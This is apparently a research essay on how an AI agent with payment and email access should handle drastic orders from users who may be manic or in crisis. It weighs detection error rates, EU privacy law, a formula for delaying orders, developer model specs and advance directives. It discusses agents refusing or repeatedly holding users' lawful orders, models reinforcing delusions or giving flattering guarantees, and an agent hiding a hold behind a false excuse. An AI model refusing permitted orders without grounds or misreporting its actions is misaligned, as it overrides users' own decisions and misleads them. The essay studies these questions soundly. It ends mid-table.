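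Data from wearable devices may be better evidence of mania than words are. In *Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients using wearable sleep and circadian rhythm features*, Lim and colleagues (2024) predicted manic episodes from sleep data with a score of 0.98 on the same measure. All 168 participants were already patients with mood disorders, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise among the general public. For alcohol, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023) reported 98% accuracy from voice recordings in *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*, but they tested only 18 people in a laboratory. Both methods need data that an agent with only typed text doesn't have.

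### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose an AI agent has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis this week. Its crisis detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alerts are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are not in crisis, but that group is so large that false alarms outnumber real cases by seven to one. NHTSA has the same problem with sober drivers. If the specificity rises to 99.9%, false alarms fall to about 1,000, and about 57% of the alerts are correct. For mania and psychosis, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, only about 6% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

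The false alarms also accumulate. If the detector made its mistakes independently each week, about 41% of users who were never in crisis would get at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the detector would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as the night worker.

A 12% chance of a crisis is enough reason to ask a question. Answering takes a few seconds for the 9,985 people flagged who are not in crisis, and everyone's answers provide more evidence. If the answers cleared nine out of ten false alarms and wrongly cleared one in ten real cases, about 55% of the remaining alerts would be right. The two steps together would have missed 285 of the 1,500 people in crisis.

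An alert is not nearly enough to justify a lockout. Freezing every flagged account would stop 9,985 people who are not in crisis from using their money in order to restrict 1,350 who are, and many of those 1,350 need to talk to someone more than they need a frozen account. Even a correct alert shows only that a person is in crisis, and she may still have the capacity to make her own decisions.

Any detector's alerts are more reliable when the condition is more common among the people being checked, so designers can improve reliability by checking only drastic orders. For example, if 5% of orders to send all of one's savings to a stranger came from users who were in crisis or impaired, about 83% of the same detector's alerts on those orders would be correct. Checking only drastic orders would also leave most conversations unexamined. However, these checks start late, and a user in crisis may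 never give a drastic order.

### People whom a detector misreads

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found that people used "I" more often the more depressed they were if they were White, but not if they were Black. Models that predicted depression from language performed poorly on Black participants, even when trained on Black participants' posts. Sehgal and colleagues also found that people with depressive symptoms used more first-person pronouns, but a detector that relied on this sign could miss many Black users in distress.

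Those users may be relying on chatbots more than most. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a survey of US adults, found that 24% used language models for their mental health, and that these users were more likely to be young, male and Black. The survey did not measure detection errors, but it suggests that these groups would be among those harmed by them.

A detector can also mistake cultural differences or disability for crisis or impairment. In some communities, a woman who says that God told her to give her money away is describing ordinary religious life. An autistic user may write bluntly about death without being in danger. Software that checks speech for signs of drinking can flag slurring caused by a stroke, and someone who types with an eye-tracking device may seem unusually slow. Comparing each user with her own baseline would help in the last two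 cases, because the slurring or slowness is normal for that user, but it would not correct errors in interpreting what a user's words mean.

Maya's diagnosis raises a similar difficulty. If the agent has access to it, giving warning signs more weight is statistically sound. But the agent would then question her on nights when she is well and just excited, though it wouldn't question other people for being excited. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for people with a diagnosis, as well as for different dialects and disabilities.

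### The privacy cost and the EU's rules

To detect mania, an agent has to draw conclusions about Maya's health from messages she wrote for other reasons. Those conclusions can harm her whether or not they are right, for example if an insurer or employer obtains them. Acting on them could also make detection harder, because Maya may stop mentioning sleepless nights if she learns that doing so may delay her payments.

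The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection extends to sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, so a note that Maya seems manic would probably qualify. A company needs a specific legal ground to process such data. One ground is Maya's explicit consent, which she could give most reliably when she is well. Another is protecting someone's vital interests when Maya is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This might apply if her life were in danger, but probably not if the only risk were to her savings.

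The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision relies on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Locking Maya out of her bank account would very likely be such a decision and asking her a question would not, which is much the same distinction that the arithmetic supports.

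The EU's AI Act generally bans "emotion recognition" in workplaces and schools and requires companies to disclose it elsewhere. Its definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's guidelines count the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not the content of the text. An agent that judged Maya's mood from her typing speed could therefore fall under these rules, while one that read her messages would not, even though the messages reveal far more.

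### Providers already scan for crisis

One objection is that these worries come too late, because AI companies already look for users in crisis. OpenAI's investigators originally searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. ChatGPT now checks for signs of suicide risk, and Anthropic has a protocol for detecting and responding to such signs in conversations with Claude. The objection has some force, since an agent built on one of these models might add little to this scanning.

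But these systems mostly trigger responses that do little harm when they are mistaken. ChatGPT refers a suicidal user to a crisis line, and anyone who doesn't need the message can ignore it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, was not referring self-harm cases to the police. ChatGPT can alert a contact, but only one the user has set up beforehand, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). A detector that is accurate enough for showing a crisis line number may be far too unreliable for blocking a payment.

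Stronger responses need people to check the alerts, and there are too few reviewers. With a billion weekly users, the detector in the example would produce more than 11 million alerts a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. Existing safeguards also miss cases. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that alerts meant for teenagers' parents did not reach them.

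A user who consents to scanning so that ChatGPT can offer her a crisis line has not agreed to let the result control her bank account. Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. The company behind Maya's agent would need to ask separately for her consent and tell her what an alert could lead to.

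## Choosing between carrying out, questioning, delaying and refusing an order

Suppose Maya agreed in the spring that her AI agent could act on warning signs, and tonight those signs leave the agent in real doubt about sending the $20,000. Besides sending the money or locking her out, it has other options, some of which would do very little harm if the doubt turned out to be mistaken.

### Six responses and their costs

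| Response | What the agent does with Maya's orders | What it costs a user who meant them |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out | Sends the money and the resignation | Nothing |
| Ask | Asks how she will pay her rent, or why it has to be tonight | A minute and some annoyance |
| Carry out a reversible part | Writes the resignation but leaves it as a draft | She has to come back and finish |
| Delay | Holds both orders until noon | Nine hours, and perhaps a missed deadline |
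| Decline this act while staying engaged | Tells her it will not make this transfer, and keeps helping with other things | She has to send the money herself, and may feel judged |
| Alert someone | Messages a person she named earlier | A loss of privacy that nobody can undo |

The table lists the responses roughly from least to most intrusive, but the user's situation can change the ranking. If the agent declines the transfer, the night worker can send the money herself through her bank's app in five minutes, whereas a hold at the bank makes her wait nine hours. A refusal is worse than a hold for someone who cannot use the app, perhaps because of a disability, since a hold eventually ends.

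Carrying out only the reversible part of an order works well for the resignation. The agent does the tedious work of drafting the letter, and the night worker can send it with one tap after her shift. Maya could also send it at 3.05 a.m., so a draft protects her only if she turns her attention to something else. Payments are harder to divide this way, since the bank may never recover money from a stranger's account. The agent could still send $500 now and the rest at noon, which would limit tonight's loss.

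Asking is riskiest when a man is reading Maya's screen, and an alert can do even more harm if it reaches the wrong person. If Maya named her partner as a trusted contact two years ago and is leaving him tonight, the alert could reveal her plan to him.

The agent has to tell the night worker which response it has chosen. If it blamed a slow bank instead, it would avoid an argument, but she would not know that she had to find another way to pay before the operation on Thursday.

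### When a delay is worth its cost

An agent that held every order would be useless, and one that held none would send Maya's savings. Four quantities help to draw the line:

- p is the probability that the user would disown the order.
- H is the loss if the agent carries out an order that she would disown.
- r is the share of that loss that a delay averts.
- d is the cost of the delay to a user who meant the order.

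A user can regret an order without disowning it. The night worker may wish next year that she had kept her savings, but she would still call the gift her own decision. Maya, once well, would attribute her order to her illness. If designers counted every likely regret in p, they would be overruling people's own decisions just because they were unwise.

If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is p × H. If it waits, it still loses p × (1 − r) × H, the part of the harm that the delay fails to avert. Waiting also costs (1 − p) × d, because users who meant the order have to wait too. A delay is therefore better when

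p × r × H > (1 − p) × d

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the agent should delay:

p = d / (d + rH)

The figures below are only illustrative.

| Order | H | r | d | Delay if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to a stranger | $20,000 | 0.7 | $50 | 0.4% |
| $30 purchase | $30 | 0.7 | $5 | 19% |
| Resignation, held until the office opens | $12,000 in lost pay | 0.3 | $1 | 0.03% |
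| $20,000 to a stranger, when a hold rarely helps | $20,000 | 0.05 | $50 | 5% |

In the first row, a hold saves $14,000 on average if the user would have disowned the order and costs $50 if she meant it, so it breaks even when 280 users meant their orders for each one who did not. A hold on the $30 purchase saves $21 and costs $5, so it breaks even at about four to one. The resignation has the lowest threshold because nobody at Maya's office will read it before nine anyway.

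If users would disown even one in 200 orders to send all their savings to a stranger, that rate would exceed the 0.4% threshold, and the agent should hold every such order, however calm the user seems. It would not need to detect mania or read the user's messages, which avoids most of the privacy problem.

The least certain number is r. A value of 0.7 is plausible if the user is drunk and will be sober by noon, or if the hold gives someone time to show the user that the stranger is a fraud. But Maya will probably still be manic at noon. If the hold averts only 5% of her expected loss, the threshold rises to about 5%, and the agent needs some evidence specific to her. A longer hold would avert more of the loss, but it would also do more harm to everyone who meant the order. A hold of several weeks, like those American brokers may use, therefore needs much stronger evidence.

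At noon the agent has to choose again. If Maya repeats the order, delaying the transfer another nine hours will probably achieve little unless somebody who knows her can reach her. A hold that the agent renews until she gives up is a refusal, and the agent should present it as one. Instead of renewing the hold, it could openly decline the transfer and leave her free to use her bank's app.

The rule also has to cover a gift that Maya splits into forty payments of $500. If delaying each one costs $10, the threshold for a single payment is about 3%, roughly eight times the threshold for the whole sum. The agent should therefore base H on the running total.

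Someone whose agent keeps delaying ordinary purchases may switch to an agent with no safeguards, and she will then have no protection when she needs it. This is another reason not to interfere with $30 purchases.

### Fleeing at 3 a.m.

If the order comes from a woman who is leaving a violent partner and has to pay for somewhere to go before he wakes, d is very large. If the danger of staying is valued at $1 million, the agent should delay her $20,000 transfer only if it is almost 99% sure that she would disown it.

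The agent usually doesn't know which user it is dealing with, so d has to be an average over everyone who really wants such an order carried out. If one in 200 of them is fleeing and a delay costs the others $50, the average is about $5,050. This raises the threshold from 0.4% to about 27%, and holding every large transfer no longer looks cheap.

That result depends almost entirely on the $1 million figure. With $100,000 the threshold would be about 4%, and with $10 million it would be about 78%. A designer can't determine the right figure from the woman's situation.

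American regulators value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. But such figures come from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for very small changes in their own risk. They don't apply to a woman in serious danger, since few people would accept any sum for a high chance of being killed. She would also bear the risk without sharing the benefit, because the hold protects Maya's savings. A bank can pay the late fees of a customer whose payment it wrongly delayed, but nobody could compensate this woman if her partner found her.

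The formula makes the opposite error when Maya is in crisis. H would be $20,000 even though she could lose her life, so a hold that saved the money but not Maya would count as a success.

Dignity doesn't fit the formula either. A hold treats a competent adult as someone who may be unable to decide, and the insult is just as great when the amount is small. A woman whose agent questions a $30 purchase because of her diagnosis may mind more than the night worker who has to wait until noon. Pricing the insult by what people would pay to avoid it would count a poor user's dignity for less than a rich user's, because the poor user has less to pay with. Compensation also wouldn't resolve a user's complaint that the decision was hers to make.

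A designer can deal with some of these cases without any arithmetic. If the bank can confirm that the receiving account belongs to the user, she still has the money after the transfer. H is then close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, so the agent should send the money. If she is paying a friend or a landlord instead, the agent could release $1,000 at once for a room and transport, and offer a quick human review of the rest. On the night when Maya is manic, this exception would cost her at most $1,000.

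### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers face the same choice when they write down how a model should treat a user who may be making a mistake. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organizes the document around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as making people better able to work things out, reach their own decisions and carry them out. Care means paying attention to the situation of anyone affected. An agent may be unable to both respect Maya's choice tonight and attend to her circumstances.

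*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the revised document that is close to her resignation, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgment with its own.

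This clearly supports asking Maya about the resignation and rules out quietly dropping her order. Whether it allows a hold is less clear, because p in the delay rule is this kind of prediction. A hold is compatible with the passage if the prediction justifies only a pause and the user still makes the decision afterwards. A refusal based on what Maya would say next month is much harder to reconcile with it. The example also depends on the user being able to reflect when prompted, which is the ability mania has impaired.

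OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists considerations for controlling the side effects of an agent's actions, such as minimizing irreversible actions, avoiding bad surprises and favouring reversible approaches. The model should balance these against finishing the task quickly. They would favour saving the resignation as a draft, but they may not cover the transfer, because losing the $20,000 is a direct effect of Maya's order and not a side effect. The October revision also made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change. If Maya told the agent at 3 a.m. to stop worrying about what it could undo, the agent would have less reason to hesitate.

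The default is to obey. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. The model was to obey unless an instruction fell into specific categories, with requests for self-harm instructions and for help with a violent act given as examples. An order to give money to a stranger resembles neither. Mowshowitz thinks the new version leaves the order of priority among instructions fundamentally unchanged.

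Under that presumption, an agent should not lecture the night worker about prudence before sending her gift. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good reply provides it without first insisting on discussing whether the business is ethical.

Anthropic has a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude is to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives while giving weight to their long-term wellbeing. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also advises that pausing for confirmation is most likely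 to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

Both companies therefore lean towards letting people make their own mistakes, and both allow an agent to raise a concern first. That settles the night worker's case but helps much less with Maya's, because an agent can favour her autonomy only if it knows whether tonight's order or her wishes in the spring better express it.

### From a written principle to a model's behaviour

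Developers train models partly on examples generated from these documents. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about the written policy before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still fall short of the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reason and then act differently in a new setting. This is likely to happen in Maya's case, because a model may have learned to be gentle with people who sound sad, and she sounds delighted.

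Another part of training rewards responses that people prefer. This protects a user poorly when her preferences temporarily differ from her usual ones. If the agent asked Maya to rate its conduct at 3.10 a.m., she would approve of an instant transfer and complain about a hold.

To check the results, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios intended to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. An outside test, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave. It used each developer's own models as judges, so bias against the developer is unlikely to explain the results. Compliance fell short by up to 20%. In one case GPT-4.1, which OpenAI wanted to be "rationally optimistic", gave a user unrealistic guarantees. An agent with that fault might agree with Maya that her money will come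 back tenfold by Friday.

### Declining an order without abandoning the user

If the agent declines the transfer, it has to continue the conversation well, especially on the night when Maya is in crisis. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used about 3,250 posts from Reddit, X and other social media, and varied two parts of the prompt: a label describing what the post disclosed, and a protocol they developed with clinicians for acknowledging distress, checking the person's immediate safety and connecting them with support. They used another model, GPT-5 nano, to assess whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving false information.

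With neither addition, Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21 to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the models rarely refused. Faults were much more widespread, with at least one in 18 to 64% of replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model.

The label led models to engage more often but did not make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B ignored fewer of the disclosures on X, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant or unreliable sources of support, rose from 14% to 63%.

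The protocol worked far better. By itself, it significantly lowered the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. When models received both the protocol and the label, about 2 to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether refusal itself was the problem. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of ordinary harmful requests, without using any examples about suicide. The same pattern predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, so models may be treating a plea for help somewhat like a dangerous request. When the researchers suppressed the pattern in two models, explicit refusals nearly disappeared, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons, so stopping a model from refusing does not by itself teach it how to respond.

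The finding means that any system that warns Maya's agent of a "possible crisis" could make the agent's replies worse unless it also gives instructions for responding. The size of the improvement is less certain because the same team adapted the scoring rubric and developed the protocol, so the rubric may reward phrases that the protocol encourages. Most of the models were also small.

The agent's explanation matters too. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses with GPT-5.5, after checking its labels against human ones. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, which places the fault in the request, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the provider's rules.

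About 90% of refusals were explicit, and none contained hedging. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. Refusals were gentlest on suicide and self-harm, but about 40% of those still presented the user's request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that British clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude, and that people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm may already feel ashamed. They did not measure how users reacted, so it is plausible but unproven that such refusals harm users.

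In 55% of the refusals, the model offered to help with another task, and in 39% it supplied a safer alternative. Maya's agent could likewise decline the transfer and offer to write a message telling the stranger that Maya will decide next week.

An agent can also use Li and colleagues' categories to decide how to word a hold. Saying "Large payments to new people wait until noon" cites a rule without accusing the night worker of anything, while saying "This would be irresponsible" condemns her for her generosity. But the agent can honestly cite the rule only if it exists and applies to everyone. If the agent is waiting because it suspects mania, it has to tell her, kindly, that something in her messages concerns it.

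### Recognizing distress and failing to act

A model may recognize that something is wrong and still go along with it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,200 simulated conversations between six models and users in growing distress. They based 30 fictional users on 40 real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. The delusions concerned a conscious AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission. Each user had two versions. Both became equally distressed over 16 turns and eventually mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others, but only one explained the distress through a delusion. This comparison isolates the effect of the delusion fairly well.

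The weaker models helped less when the delusion was present. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards support at least once in 66% of the ordinary conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. The models still detected the distress, rating it at least moderate in 88% or more of the delusional turns in that phase when Aquilina and colleagues had them assess it before replying.

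Two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 53 to 61% for the three weakest models. Both were also more likely to intervene when a delusion was present. A user can choose which model runs an agent such as OpenClaw, so her safety may depend on a model she picked because it was cheaper.

Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that the weaker models build up "narrative debt", meaning that what they have already accepted makes it harder for them to change course. In delusional conversations, models tended to intervene less when they had gone along with the user's premise for long runs of turns (a correlation of −0.44). An AI agent could build up "narrative debt" through its actions too. If it has spent the night researching the stranger's mission and designing a logo for it, it may treat the $20,000 as just the next step in the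 task.

Asking a model to assess distress first did not reduce its support for delusions. That support clearly fell only when the model was told to assess whether the user was delusional and then plan its response. This fits what Goel and colleagues found about pairing recognition with guidance, but the method works only if the assessment is right. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the ordinary distressed turns, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the actual delusions. With payments, similar error rates would delay most anxious customers' orders or approve most deluded customers' orders.

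The study used simulated users and did not cover mania itself. One of the delusions in it is close to Maya's belief that she recognized the stranger from his first three words. But her mood is high, so an agent that waits for signs of distress may see none.

### What users later regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which runs Claude.ai. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's.

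About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that includes people in acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. Vulnerable users were more likely to be in conversations with some potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration. At that volume, these rates would mean about 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable people and 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

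In about one in 5,600 conversations (0.018%), users had already taken actions that apparently conflicted with their own values. Typically they had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude drafted, and regretted it, sometimes at once. Some said "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never come back to mention it.

These users had to copy the text and press send themselves. The AI agent sends Maya's resignation letter for her, so she loses that last chance to reread it. The study is therefore some evidence for leaving emotional messages as drafts, though it did not test whether drafts reduce regret.

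User ratings are also a poor guide to a user's welfare. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of approving ratings than average. Even a preference model, which scores responses during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, although its developers had trained it to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to hand over decisions, which is not always a mistake.

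Their definition can support both sides of the argument. If Maya's deeper values include being able to pay her rent, an agent that sends the money helps her act against them. But Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own values for hers, even with kind intentions. An agent that kept refusing the night worker because generosity seemed unwise would be substituting its own values in this way.

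### Few tests of what agents do

None of these four studies tested an AI agent that could spend money or send email. Goel and colleagues graded single written replies, as did Li and colleagues, and Aquilina and colleagues graded simulated chats. Sharma and colleagues studied real use, but they first filtered out conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical tool use.

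Many of the failures that Transluce found arose in practical tasks, so a model that responds well in conversation may not act well. Tests that give models tools, such as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tend to measure whether agents exceed their permission, but an agent that makes Maya's transfer would not be exceeding its permission.

A suitable test would give the agent a simulated bank account and mailbox, and send it the same two orders from Maya in mania, Maya in crisis, the night worker and the woman who is fleeing. The earlier messages would differ, and some cases would contain no clues. Researchers would report separately how many orders the agent wrongly carried out and how many it wrongly held, because a combined total would hide who was harmed by the errors. They would have to check both the transcript and the account balance at noon, because an agent can write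 a thoughtful message about waiting after it has sent the money.

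## Instructions given in advance and people named to step in

An advance instruction is a direction a person gives while well about how to treat their later orders. In the spring, when Maya was well and knew her mania might return, the AI agent could have asked her which orders to distrust and whom to call. Without her answers, it has to guess at 3 a.m. what she would want if she were well. Psychiatric patients and gamblers already use advance instructions to limit what they can do later, with mixed results.

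### Directives for psychiatric care

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which someone with capacity states how clinicians should treat her in a future crisis. She might name a drug that suits her or a hospital she wants to avoid. In a self-binding directive, she also consents to compulsory admission and treatment, and asks clinicians to go ahead even if she refuses at the time. Many people call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

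Good evidence supports ordinary directives. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) followed 394 French adults with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or a related illness who had had a compulsory admission in the past year. Half could write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone employed for their own experience of mental illness. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of those receiving usual care.

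Only 29 people in the first group used their directives in a crisis, and clinicians followed them in 22 cases. Yet 26 fewer people in that group had a compulsory admission, so following the directives could not explain the whole difference even if it had prevented an admission in all 22 cases. Thinking through a crisis beforehand, or having the peer worker's company, probably helped too.

Self-binding directives are rarer. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares three legal systems, and only the Dutch one provides for them in law. There, an independent physician checks that the person has capacity when writing the directive. It has to describe the circumstances that should trigger treatment, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop. In England and Wales, a person can ask in advance for admission when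 certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker still have to agree that she needs it. German law does not let people arrange compulsory treatment on their own terms.

The Dutch system is too slow for many crises. Legal approval can take more than four weeks, while a person can become seriously ill within days. People also disagree about when a directive should take effect, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) found in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, based on 21 interviews with patients, professionals and a policy expert. One patient's sister called to warn staff that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister was clearly right. Another patient found it hard to tell acceptable excitement from hypomania, a milder form of mania.

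Members of the Dutch team have proposed that a trusted person and the psychiatrist apply together to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would be fast for a hospital admission, but a payment takes a second, so an AI agent would have to hold the money first and let people argue about Maya's condition afterwards.

### What people with bipolar disorder say they want

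In late 2017 researchers asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether it was a good idea for a person's advance plan to stand "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said yes. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 565 who also explained their view. Of these, 82% were in favour, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were against.

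Among the supporters, 89% said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that the plans she made when well were her "true wishes" and that she would be mortified if anyone overruled them. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

The opponents deserve attention because an instruction would bind people like them too if designers made it a default. Twenty-six of the 65 argued that their thinking when ill was still valid. One respondent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and said it made them productive and moved their life on in important ways.

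These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. The response rate was under 6%, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The question was also about treatment, so someone who would let a psychiatrist overrule her might still object to software holding her money.

*Why have I not been told about this?* reports that 88% of people in the same survey wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a London mental health trust had helped patients write 77 advance choice documents after it began offering them as part of routine care. Staff lacked time, and patients doubted that anyone would find and honour the documents in a crisis. An AI agent has an advantage over a hospital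 here, because it could keep Maya's instruction and consult it when she gives the order.

### Self-exclusion and spending blocks

Gamblers have simpler arrangements, such as Gamstop, a free British scheme that shuts a person out of all licensed online gambling sites. She chooses a term of six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025). She can't cancel early, and when the term ends she has to ask for the exclusion to be removed.

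Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its self-exclusion scheme, more than half of whom had chosen five years. It also reported that in December 2025, more than half of those who chose at least five years also chose automatic renewal. Many gamblers evidently want a stronger commitment than the minimum. But in a 2024 evaluation commissioned by Gamstop, 8% of more than 4,600 users said they had used unlicensed or illegal sites.

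Many British banks let customers block gambling payments. At Monzo, an app-based bank, the customer turns the block on herself and sets a cooldown of between two days and a year, according to Monzo's *Managing your gambling spend*. The software then blocks card payments that carry the gambling industry's category code. If she wants to gamble again, she has to wait out the cooldown, which she can't shorten once she has set it. Payments to a gambling company that uses the wrong code can still go through.

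Monzo has reported that fewer than 10% of users turn off its gambling block, and that over half of people with such blocks spent less on gambling or nothing at all. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people often turn the block on after an unusually bad spell, which tends to be followed by a better one. Customers' average daily gambling spending tripled in the week before they activated Monzo's block, according to Finextra's *Researchers use bank data to understand how to reduce gambling related harm*.

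Users seem to prefer long waits. Nearly 60% of people with experience of gambling said a cooling-off period should exceed 48 hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Bank card gambling blockers*. After Monzo raised its maximum to a year, the average cooldown customers chose rose from three months to ten, according to GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone*. Lack of awareness is a bigger obstacle. About four in five large British current account providers offer a gambling block, but almost six in ten people in one survey had never heard of them, according to Heffron's *Bank gambling blocks* (2026).

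A gambling block also gives less protection if staff can lift it early. In July 2020 a customer, Mr F, asked Monzo to remove his block immediately, although removal normally took 48 hours. An employee asked why it was urgent and whether his circumstances had changed. Mr F replied that he gambled responsibly, had never turned the block on and wanted to bet on that evening's football. The employee lifted the block, and Mr F lost more than £750.

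Mr F then told Monzo that he had a gambling problem and asked for his money back. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3384239*, an investigator proposed £200 in compensation, but the ombudsman rejected the complaint in the final decision. He noted that Mr F still wanted to gamble 18 hours after first asking for the block to be lifted, so waiting another 30 hours might have made no difference. In August a specialist team, by then aware of his problem, questioned Mr F and lifted the block early again. If staff can lift a block whenever the customer gives plausible answers, a determined customer will usually get it lifted.

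| Arrangement | Trigger | Who confirms it | How the person undoes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric advance directive | A crisis in which she cannot decide about treatment | Clinicians | She rewrites it while she has capacity | Fewer compulsory admissions in trials |
| Dutch self-binding directive | Circumstances she described in advance | A court | She changes it while well, or treatment reaches the time limit she set | Surveys and interviews, mostly favourable |
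| Gamstop | Her registration | Nobody | She waits out the term and then asks for removal | Wide use, but some users turn to unlicensed sites |
| Monzo's gambling block | A payment with a gambling code | Nobody, since software reads the code | She waits out the cooldown she chose | Few people turn it off, but no comparison group |

Gamstop and the bank block work at any hour because nobody has to judge the user's state of mind. The directives depend on that judgment, and the Dutch procedure stalls at that step. Maya's instruction should therefore start with a rule about the order itself and include questions about her health only for a longer hold.

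### A sample instruction for Maya's agent

Maya might write the following in the spring.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
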